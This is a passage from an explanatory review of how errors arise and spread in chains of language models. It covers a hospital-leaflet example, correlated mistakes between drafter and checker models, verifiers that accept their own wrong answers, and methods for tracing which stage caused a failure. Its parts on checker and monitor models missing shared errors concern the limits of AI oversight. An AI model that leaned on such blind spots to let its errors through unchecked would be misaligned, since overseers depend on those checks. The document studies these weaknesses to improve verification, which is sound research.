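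All of these tests asked models to answer questions, whereas a stylizer receives a text that already contains the answers, so they provide little evidence about how well a warm model preserves a draft. If anything, they support using a separate stylizer, because the model that chooses the facts then needs no training or instruction in warmth. That benefit disappears if the stylizer changes the claims along with the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues used such a restyling step to make their training data. They told GPT-4o to preserve the exact meaning, then compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. If some of the unchecked replies had lost a hedge, the warm models may have learned to overstate claims as well as to sound warm.

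### Where overstatement begins in health news

Chains of human writers had this problem long before chains of models. A university study reaches the public through a journal article, a press release and a news story, each with a different writer. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared the three for research from 20 British universities in 2011, using 462 press releases and 668 news stories.

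For studies that had found only a correlation, the main claim in each journal article, press release and news story was rated for strength on a seven-point scale. A press release or news story counted as overstated if its claim was stronger than the one in the journal article. The upper part of the scale runs from "might increase cancer risk" through "can increase" to "increases", so a stylizer that changes "may cut readmissions" to "cuts readmissions" moves the claim up two steps.

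A third of the press releases overstated the causal claim. When the release did so, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. The pattern was similar for advice to readers (58 and 17 percent) and for applying animal studies to humans (86 and 10 percent). At these rates, about 70 percent of the news stories that overstated the causal claim followed a press release that had done the same. Journalists seem to have introduced the overstatement in the other 30 percent.

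In the terms used for Barrak's chain, the journalists repaired about 19 percent of the overstated claims they received and spoiled 18 percent of the others. This assumes they worked from the press release. Sumner and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational, since something in the research article could have led both the press release writer and the journalist to exaggerate. A later study of 2014 and 2015, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, again found a strong association. A builder with a chain of models can test the causal question directly by giving the stylizer two drafts that differ only in the word "may".

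If most overstatement starts in the press release, the obvious remedy is to correct it there, as Sumner and colleagues recommend. They assign most of the responsibility to scientists rather than press officers, because scientists help draft most press releases and have to approve them. Journalists still have a duty to check their sources, even when the error began earlier. Sumner and colleagues see competition between universities and the pressure on journalists to write more in less time as the underlying causes.

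Responsibility is similarly divided in the hospital's case. Even when the stylizer drops "may", somebody at the hospital or its supplier wrote the instruction to sound clear and warm, decided what the stylizer could see, and approved the leaflet.

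## When the checking model makes the same mistake

A checker that reads the hospital's leaflet after the drafter is useful only if it rejects some of the false claims the drafter accepted. Builders often expect a chain of different models to correct itself in this way, because models from different companies should make different mistakes. When both models accept the same false claim, nothing prompts anyone to look at it again. The rate of this false agreement depends on how many errors each model makes and how much those errors overlap.

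### Two error rates and a correlation

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the rate from three quantities. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. For any false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if not, and define E₂ the same way for the second. The rate of false agreement, FA, is then the average of E₁ × E₂. That average equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of E₁ and E₂, and the covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

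FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time, and the weaker model catches 90 percent of the better model's errors. A correlation of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points to that shared rate (0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, where the last two factors are the standard deviations of the models' errors). Both then accept the same false claim about 2.5 percent of the time, and the weaker model catches only about half of the better model's errors. In the worst case, the shared rate is 5 percent and the weaker model catches none of them.

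Each model is equally accurate in all three cases, so a builder can't tell from error rates alone how much a second model will help. The choice of which model does the checking also matters. At a correlation of 0.3, the better model exposes about three quarters of the weaker one's errors, while the weaker model exposes half of the better one's. Exposing an error only means that the models disagree, so the builder still needs another way to determine which is right.

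### What a different family changes

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open models from five families, the largest with 405 billion parameters. The models judged fixed claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from a text and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers recorded each model's yes-or-no answers and trained two kinds of probe, which are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

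The comparison of model families is based on the two kinds of probe. With one kind, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8. With the other kind, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so knowing that two models come from different families does little to predict the rate for that pair.

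One reason is that two of the families had only one model each. Those two models appeared only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. Without them, mixed pairs were about as accurate as the others and their errors were still less correlated, but false agreement fell by one point at most. The main reason is that about half of all false agreement came from the formula's p₁p₂ term, which doesn't shrink when the correlation does.

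The same formula can compare possible checkers for a drafter that accepts 10 percent of false claims.

| Checker | Its error rate | Correlation with the drafter | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| Equally accurate, less similar | 5% | 0.2 | 1.8% |
| More accurate, equally similar | 2.5% | 0.3 | 1.7% |
| Less accurate, less similar | 10% | 0.2 | 2.8% |

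A less similar checker that makes twice as many errors therefore lets more falsehoods through than the original checker. Gorbett and colleagues saw the effect of accuracy directly when they replaced the models' answers with probe readings. False agreement fell from 13.3 to 9.1 percent, although the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors.

These were all open models, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in those that have it. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similarly small family effect among 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. On a mix of tests, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder one, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

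Two papers had already raised the problem in 2025. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Two strong models may therefore make fewer errors than two weak ones but have a larger proportion of those errors in common.

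### Why more checkers add little

A builder might hope to get around this by adding checkers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it. This is close to deciding whether a source supports a claim. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry as much information as

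k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. However many similar judges a builder adds, the number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. In three datasets, the best single judge did about as well as the majority vote of all nine or clearly better.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items in the main dataset, and that answer was wrong 29 times, meaning it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the overlap may reflect ambiguous sentences rather than shared mistakes.

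Mathematics problems have clearer answers, and Chen found shared failures there too. In a larger test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 competition problems, or 5.2 percent. Voting among the models could not have solved these problems, because none had the right answer. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2 percent, so pairwise correlations seem to understate how often a large group fails together. With only 17 cases, the exact rate is uncertain, and an error in the answer key would count against every model.

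### Asking about the opposite

The formula needs claims already labelled true or false, which a running chain doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask each model about the two separately. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The rate of such cases is a guaranteed minimum for the rate of false agreement.

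The check can't detect cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent and look exactly like two correct answers. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those both also accept the true one. The check reveals the six and misses the other four. No statistic calculated from the same answers can reveal those four without an assumption about which claims are true.

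The check's detection rate depends on how the models tend to answer. On their uncorrected answers, it detected 71 to 98 percent of false agreement, depending on the dataset, partly because the models said yes too readily. When the researchers corrected for that tendency, it detected 30 to 78 percent. If a model always answered opposites consistently, the check would detect none of its errors, however many it made.

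The hospital would also have to write the opposites carefully. "The drug helps some patients" and "The drug fails to help some patients" can both be true, so a model that accepts both may not be mistaken.

### Reviewing its own work

In all these tests, the models judged fixed claims. A checker in a chain instead reads text that it or another model wrote, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated in that setting.

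A model is at a disadvantage when it reviews its own text in the conversation where it wrote it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often miss errors in their own output but correct the same errors in outside text. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5 percent. It may well be smaller in newer models that reason at length, since many of them re-examine their work without being told to.

Starting a new session that shows the reviewer only the finished text is an easy precaution, but its benefit is uncertain. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 texts containing 150 planted errors. It scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent, clearly better than the 21.7 percent for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the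 original session scored 27.1 percent, and the fresh session's lead over that could easily be chance. The paper's first version reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but that result came from only the first of three runs. Many chains already give the reviewer a fresh session because each stage is a separate call, though not if the builder passes the drafter's whole conversation to the reviewer.

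A fresh session also doesn't remove a model's preference for its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models that answer questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers in a fresh session, with the image in view, they accepted an average of 71.0 percent of the wrong ones. These models might accept almost any answer, so the researchers also had each one judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had produced them.

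All six verifiers were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the error was the verifier's own, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. A verifier that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70 to 90 percent of its own.

When the models answered the question again without seeing the first attempt, they still repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0 percent of cases, so seeing the proposed answer can't be the main cause. The models misread the image in the same way twice. They were fairly small and the images were difficult, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform when comparing a leaflet with a trial report. The preference for a model's own errors is more likely to carry over,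 because it appeared in every model tested.

The risk that a checker will repeat the original mistake is the best argument for using a different model to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 open models as solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems. It measured how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. The gain was largest when the verifier came from another family and smallest when a model verified itself. Stronger reasoning models gained especially little from checking themselves but were better at checking others.

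The comparison somewhat favours mixed pairs, because a strong model's partners from other families are often weaker and make more errors for it to filter out. But verifiers were more likely to accept wrong solutions when the solver's work resembled their own, even when the solver came from another family. So Lu and colleagues and Gorbett and colleagues can both be right. Using models from different families may make little difference when they judge a claim that neither wrote, but much more when the alternative is a model judging its own work.

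### One review by another model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared using two review calls on one model with splitting them between two models. The 30 texts, the same as in the earlier experiment, were ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, or 42.7 percent. One fresh review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85, or 56.7 percent. The 14-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

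The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using different models. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 texts with two GPT-5.4 reviews, those two found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model from a third company, scored no higher overall than Claude reviewing its own text.

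The two reviewers also missed many of the same errors. Claude missed 94, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The formula for false agreement, applied to missed errors instead of accepted claims, gives a correlation of about 0.31, close to the value in the worked example.

The results on documents are the best evidence that using a different model helps in itself. On the tutorials, all six combinations of outside model and instructions scored higher (30.1 to 42.1 percent) than all four ways of having Claude review its own text (17.4 to 24.5 percent). Even the lightweight model did better than Claude there, which reviewer strength can't easily explain. On code, however, Claude's fresh review scored highest. Song did not test these differences for significance.

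The scoring program may have lowered Claude's score in the headline comparison, because it compared the wording of each finding with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English. The language mismatch can't explain the whole result on the tutorials, because Claude's other reviews were mostly in Korean and did no better. The program could also give credit for naming the right line without identifying the error, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

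Song also doubts the records. The Claude reviews survive only as transcriptions, without the model's raw output. In one run, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files, so Song excluded that run and describes the other Claude records as unverified. The headline comparison also used a favourable run. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0 to 42.7 percent. Mixed pairs therefore have a fairly consistent advantage, but its size and cause remain uncertain.

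### A different model, a stronger one or the source

Using a different model as the checker is worthwhile when the author model would otherwise check its own work, as long as the new model is about as accurate. If the candidates differ widely in accuracy, the more accurate one will usually help more, because a lower error rate reduces both terms of the formula. The choice also depends on the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that models with similar overall scores made different kinds of error. Claude Opus 4.7 was fairly lenient about missing steps when judging how a model had carried out a task, but strict about factual details in research reports.

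The hospital could test candidate pairs of models by planting false claims in its old leaflets and counting how many both models accept. With 400 planted claims, a false agreement rate of 2.5 percent would produce about ten cases. That is enough to distinguish the rate from 0.5 percent but not from 1.8 percent, so a small difference between pairs isn't a good reason to prefer one.

The choice of checking model makes little difference if the checker lacks the evidence, as Singh and Pawar's reviewer did. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. The answer to a puzzle is often easier to check than to find, while checking a factual answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. A drug's effect in one trial is an extreme case of a factual question. If the checker has the trial report, it only has to compare the answer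 with the report.

Even then, asking the model a narrow question is safer than asking for a general verdict. Jin and colleagues got better results when the models turned a proposed answer into a small question about the image, answered it without seeing the proposed answer, and used the result to accept or reject the proposal. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell to about 40 percent, which is still high, and they also rejected more right answers. For the leaflet, a model that hasn't seen the draft could report the trial's percentage, and a program could compare it with the leaflet's figure.

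Deterministic tests can compare whole program descriptions as well as single figures. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model describe what a program should do in two formal languages with different structures. They accepted the description only if a solver, a program that proves logical statements, could prove the two versions equivalent. In one example, 8 of 30 ordinary attempts shared the same error and only 5 were correct, so a vote would have chosen the error. The method raised the share of accepted descriptions that were correct by 12.0 percent over the best alternative on one set of programming tasks, and by 42.9 percent on another.

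The solver proves only that the two versions agree. If the model gets the task wrong the same way both times, the proof succeeds even though the description is wrong. A program that compares the leaflet's 21 percent with the trial report's 12 percent avoids this problem, provided that the program picks out the right figure, because one of the figures comes from the source.

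## Tracing a falsehood back to the stage that introduced it

A program that compares the leaflet's 21 percent with the trial report's 12 can show that the leaflet is wrong, but not which stage wrote 21. Someone at the hospital could find out by reading the plan and the draft. That isn't practical for a chain that produces thousands of texts, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Some trace a claim back through the texts until they find no earlier support for it, which shows where the falsehood entered. Others work out what to repair by looking for the step that would have made the result correct if a model had done it properly.

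### Following a claim backwards

VeriTrail, the method of Metropolitansky and Larson, starts from a graph of all the texts that a chain read or wrote. An arrow runs from one text to another if a model read the one in order to write the other. In the hospital's chain, arrows run from the trial report and the web page to the plan, from the plan to the draft, and from the draft to the leaflet. Texts that come from outside the chain are the source text, and VeriTrail takes them as correct. The search begins once the chain has finished:

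1. A model splits the finished text into claims. It also breaks each claim into smaller parts, which later serve as a guide to relevant evidence.
2. For each claim, a program numbers the sentences in the texts that the last stage read. A model then lists the numbers of all sentences that strongly suggest the claim, or any part of it, is true or false. The program discards numbers that don't exist, so the model can't invent a sentence.
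3. A model judges from this evidence whether the claim is fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive. If there is no evidence, the claim counts as not fully supported.
4. The search moves one stage back. If the verdict was "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it follows only the texts that supplied evidence. If the verdict was "not fully supported", it follows every text it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
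5. The search stops when it has reached the source text, or earlier if it gets q verdicts of "not fully supported" in a row. The user chooses q.

If the final verdict is "not fully supported", VeriTrail looks for the earliest text in which it found support for the claim. That text contains the claim but its sources don't support it, so the stage that wrote the text probably introduced the error. If the search stops after q failed checks without ever finding support, VeriTrail attributes the error to the last stage. If it never finds support and some verdicts were inconclusive, it names no stage.

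The table shows what this procedure would do with the leaflet if q were 3 and every verdict were right.

| Claim in the leaflet | Does the draft support it? | Does the plan? | Does the source text? | Stage named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The figure for the reduction is roughly 21 percent | Yes | No | No | Drafter |
| The finding covers patients of every age | No | No | No | Stylizer |
| Patients should stop taking the other medicine | Yes | Yes | Only if the web page counts | None, or the planner |
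| The drug cuts readmissions by roughly 21 percent for all patients | No | No | No | Stylizer |

The last row is a problem because it is the sentence that appears in the leaflet. The draft said that the drug "may" cut readmissions "in adults under 65", so it doesn't support the stylizer's stronger version, and the search traces the error to the stylizer. The drafter's wrong figure is in the same claim but gets no separate verdict, because VeriTrail uses the parts of a claim only to find evidence. A hospital that repaired the stylizer and ran the search again would find the drafter's error. It could find both errors at once by splitting the text into smaller claims before the search.

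The other limit is that VeriTrail does not flag the advertisement if the web page counts as source text. It does return the sentences it relied on, so a person who read them would see that the advice came from a web page, not the trial.

### What the stopping rule changes

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on summaries of 22 novels and on answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. Models had summarised the novels in layers, first section by section and then by merging the summaries. The news answers came from GraphRAG, a system in which a model lists the people, organisations and relationships in the articles and writes reports on groups of them. The model then drafts partial answers from the reports and combines them. People had checked each of the 1,294 claims against the source text and found 14 percent of those about the novels and 26 percent of those about the news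 unsupported.

The strongest rival method retrieved the source passages most similar to a claim and asked a model for a single verdict. All results in the table used GPT-4o.

| Method | Novels: unsupported claims caught | Novels: flagged claims that were unsupported | News: unsupported claims caught | News: flagged claims that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% |
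| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| Retrieval and one verdict | 69.8% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 66.4% |

With q = 1, VeriTrail catches most unsupported claims, but about half of the claims it flags are actually supported. Overlooking a single sentence is enough to make it flag a supported claim. In one case, the model found the line about Nike's clothing sales falling by high single digits in a region, but missed the heading several lines above that identified the region as North America. A higher q lets the search find the missing support further back, but it also gives a lenient model more chances to accept an unsupported claim. On a subset of the news claims, the share of unsupported claims caught fell from 88.6 percent at q = 1 to 45.5 percent at q = 5. The hospital would surely prefer q = 1, because checking a false alarm takes a few minutes of reading, while a missed error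 could reach patients.

Searching backward from the claim was not the main reason detection improved. Metropolitansky and Larson kept the backward search but replaced the model that picks sentences with a similarity search. This version did worse than plain retrieval on the novels but better on the news. So using a model to pick the evidence helped on both, while the backward search helped only on the news. The main argument for the backward search is that it can locate errors.

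Cost depends mostly on the model. With GPT-4o and q = 3, a news claim cost $2.12 to check, not much less than the $2.41 that Metropolitansky and Larson paid for human annotation. Gemini 2.5 Flash with q = 1 cost 14 cents and still outperformed the rival methods. An average news answer had 28 claims, so checking a whole answer cost about $59 with GPT-4o or about $4 with Gemini.

### The stages that VeriTrail named

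In both systems, VeriTrail most often traced errors to a middle stage. For the novels, it traced 47 percent of the errors it caught to the stage that merged section summaries, 32 percent to the final summary and 20 percent to the section summaries. For the news answers, it traced 41 percent to the reports on groups of people and organisations, 22 percent to the final answer and the rest to three other stages. If these figures are right, comparing the last stage's output with its input would miss most of the errors.

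The samples are small. The percentages are averages over 13 versions of VeriTrail for the novels and 15 for the news, with different models and settings. Each version contributed an average of only 24 correctly caught claims for the novels and 32 for the news, so 47 percent is about eleven claims. Its published confidence interval runs from 42 to 53 percent, but that counts a claim as new evidence each time another version catches it. With 24 independent claims, the interval would run from about 27 to 67 percent, which is too wide to rank the middle stage above the last one.

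Metropolitansky and Larson also report no human check of the stages that VeriTrail named. Their annotators judged only whether the source text supported the claims in the final output. The evidence for the named stages is that different versions of VeriTrail spread the errors over the stages in similar proportions. This suggests that the settings have little effect, but versions that share a procedure can share its mistakes, as the leaflet's combined claim shows. Someone could test the named stages directly by reading the few dozen claims alongside the intermediate texts, or by planting errors at known stages as Singh and Pawar did.

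A middle stage could still plausibly have introduced the falsehood. Each one has to condense many texts into one, and in Bu and colleagues' mathematics chains, handoffs that condensed a problem caused most of the damage.

### The step that would have saved the run

VeriTrail needs a source text to compare with. Many groups of models have no such text because they do tasks such as finding a fact on the web. For these groups, the usual question is which step caused the failure. A step is one action by one agent (a model in a particular role), and a run is the full sequence of steps. An agent may act dozens of times in a run, so finding the step is harder than finding the agent. In the hospital's chain, the two tasks are the same because each stage acts once.

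The most common definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τₜ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. A step passes the counterfactual test if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0, meaning that correcting it turns failure into success. The decisive error is the earliest step that passes:

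t* = min{t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0}.

Chen and colleagues use a different definition in the benchmark they published in April 2026. They look for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every feasible continuation of the run fails.

The earlier example of a fact-checking model that passes the drafter's 21 percent shows the difference. Assume that this model has the trial report.

| Step | Would doing this step correctly have saved the figure? | Could the figure still come out right afterwards? |
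|---|---|---|
| The planner copies 12 percent | It made no mistake | Yes |
| The drafter writes 21 percent | Yes | Yes, because the fact-checker can still correct it |
| The fact-checker accepts 21 percent | Yes | No |
| The stylizer keeps 21 percent | It may not change figures | No |

The decisive error is the drafter's under Zhang and colleagues' definition but the fact-checker's under Chen and colleagues'. Without a fact-checker, it would be the drafter's under both, so their results differ only when a later stage had the job and the means to correct the mistake.

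The point of no return depends on what counts as feasible. Language models are partly random, so a stylizer might restore the 12 percent by luck. Read literally, the definition would therefore often pick out the last step of a run. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking which component was expected to catch the error. That is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on what each component was assigned to do as well as on what happened. If nobody has written down that the fact-checker must verify figures, we can't use the definition to decide whether it failed.

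Other papers mix the definitions. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which an agent introduced the responsible error, which would be the drafter's. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes its target as the step where failure becomes unrecoverable, which would be the fact-checker's. But it tests its system on runs labeled by where researchers planted an error. A method can therefore lose points for an answer that is right under its own definition.

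### When several steps pass the test

In the example, both the drafter and the fact-checker pass the counterfactual test, because either could have prevented the wrong figure. Every stage that could have repaired an error passes the test, as does the stage that made it, so more steps pass in a chain with more checks. Choosing the earliest step gives a single answer but omits every missed chance to catch the error. The blame rule for the planner, executor and critic chain also omits these missed chances when it assigns an unrepaired error to the planner.

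That choice is reasonable for someone who wants to stop the error from arising, but less useful for someone who wants the easiest repair. If the drafter gets one figure in a thousand wrong and the fact-checker misses half of those errors, improving the fact-checker may well be easier than improving the drafter, but a list of earliest errors would not include the fact-checker's misses.

The leaflet raises a different problem because it has three separate faults, and correcting only one still leaves it wrong. Under a strict reading, no single step passes the test, so the run has no decisive error. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the later steps are adjusted "to ensure correctness", but that assumption also removes the later faults. The decisive error is then the planner's decision to include the advertisement, and the result leaves out both the 21 percent and the lost age limit.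 Testing one claim at a time solves the problem because each claim is treated as a separate run with its own outcome. VeriTrail does this, while the benchmarks for failed runs give each run one outcome.

In some failed runs, no step is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) removed 12 of 100 failed runs while preparing a test set because nothing the agent did had caused the failure. A method that always names a step would have wrongly blamed one in each of those 12 runs.

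### How often the search finds the right step

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 systems. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. Each was unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels, and they settled those by discussion.

The researchers then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways. In the all-at-once method, it read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged a mistake. In the binary search, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this with the chosen half until one step was left. The table averages the results over the two types of system in the benchmark, with and without the correct answer to the task.

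| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

GPT-4o named the responsible agent most accurately when it could see the whole run at once, but it named the step most accurately when it read closely. Its best result for steps was still barely better than chance. Combining the two methods raised step accuracy on one system from 7.9 to 12.3 percent, but used nearly nine times as many tokens as the all-at-once method.

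Attribution was difficult partly because the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone. On their own 220 failed runs, adding the inputs and a description of the system raised step accuracy from 17 to 30 percent and agent accuracy from 54 to 66 percent. Step accuracy rose to 33.3 percent when they also repeated a run from a suspected step, with an instruction to avoid the suspected mistake, and watched the next three steps. This is closer to a real counterfactual test than reading a log, but three steps can't show whether the whole run would have succeeded.

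Errors near the start were especially hard to find. In one system with a central planner, the search found 8 percent of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run and 52 percent of those in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until something later goes wrong.

The best recent results on Who&When come from methods that reconstruct how information moved through a run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) introduced one called EMFA. It finds the step where the failure became visible and traces back to the steps that supplied the information used there. A model then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error arose, spread, changed form or was corrected. EMFA separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Each search proposes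 at most two candidates, and a model judges which one, if corrected, would have saved the run.

Liao and colleagues compared EMFA with earlier methods, including AgenTracer, which is a small model trained on labelled failures, and CHIEF, which arranges a run as a graph of causes. The "hand-built" runs all come from one system and can exceed 100 steps. The "generated" runs have at most ten steps and come from teams that a program assembled for each task.

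| Method | Hand-built: right agent | Hand-built: right step | Generated: right agent | Generated: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

This is a large improvement on 2025, but EMFA's lead over CHIEF is small. EMFA found the right step in only two more of the 58 hand-built runs than CHIEF did. The comparison is also rough because many of the figures for earlier methods come from those methods' own papers. EMFA did best with GPT-4o and worse with three newer models, perhaps because its developers designed its instructions for GPT-4o.

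The model that makes EMFA's final choice estimates what a correction would have done, without rerunning the task. The experts who labelled Who&When also judged this without reruns, so a high score means agreement with their judgement, and neither the score nor the labels prove what caused a failure. For a chain as short as the hospital's, the generated runs are the better guide, and on those the best method still identifies the wrong step half the time.

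### How far to trust the labels

Experts often disagree about which steps are faulty. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts agreed on only 16.2 percent, while 56.1 percent were marked by just one expert. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

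The study therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them and scores a model on how well its ranking matches. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. A ranking score gives partial credit and exact accuracy doesn't, so the researchers go too far when they conclude that models had seemed poor at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. The experts also had no counterfactual rule, which probably increased their disagreement. But the ranking is still useful, because a developer can start with the step that everyone marks.

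Planting errors avoids the need for expert opinion. Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, planted one error in each and kept those that then failed. This gives much better evidence of cause than reading a log. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) also planted errors, but labelled the planted step as decisive whenever the run failed, even though some of those runs might have failed anyway.

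Wording alone can also reveal a planted error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step separately. On one system in Who&When Pro, it found the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found it in 58.8 percent. On another system, the classifier found 95.2 percent of planted errors from the agent's reasoning alone. Because it couldn't compare a step with earlier ones, it must have relied on something in the wording of the planted steps.

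The first system had an even simpler clue to the faulty step. Planting an error there left no written reasoning in the steps that followed, so the last step with reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained four models on these labels, and all four reached at least 99.7 percent accuracy. Their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers filled the later steps with reasoning about the task. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points.

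A third benchmark, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural errors. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one step at a time each found 50.3 percent of its 163 errors. But the classifier found 65.7 percent of the planted errors and 20.0 percent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 percent of the planted errors and 54.5 percent of the natural ones. The planted and natural errors involved different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. A hospital choosing a method should still give more weight to results on natural errors, because those are the kind its drafter will make.

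### Using the result to train a stage

An attribution could also help train the stage at fault. When a group of models learns from the outcome of a whole run, every stage in a failed run gets the same low reward. A planner that copied 12 percent correctly is penalised as much as the drafter that changed it to 21. If the builder knew that the drafter had introduced the error, they could penalise the drafter alone, or collect its errors and their corrections as training examples.

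*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) surveys several ways to produce such separate signals. One gives each component its own reward, learned by rerunning the components after it. Another tries several continuations from each decision and averages their outcomes. These methods need extra models, labels or runs, and can still attribute a mistake to the wrong component. The survey concludes that there is still no efficient, reliable way to give each agent in a group feedback on its own mistakes.

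Training has clearly improved the models that do the attributing. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), AgenTracer began as an open model with 8 billion parameters and learned from about 2,500 labelled failures. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, it found the right step two to three times as often as GPT-4o did when reading step by step. This doesn't show that a drafter trained on the results would make fewer errors. Many of the penalties would go to stages that hadn't introduced the error, because even the best method names the wrong step in half of the short runs.

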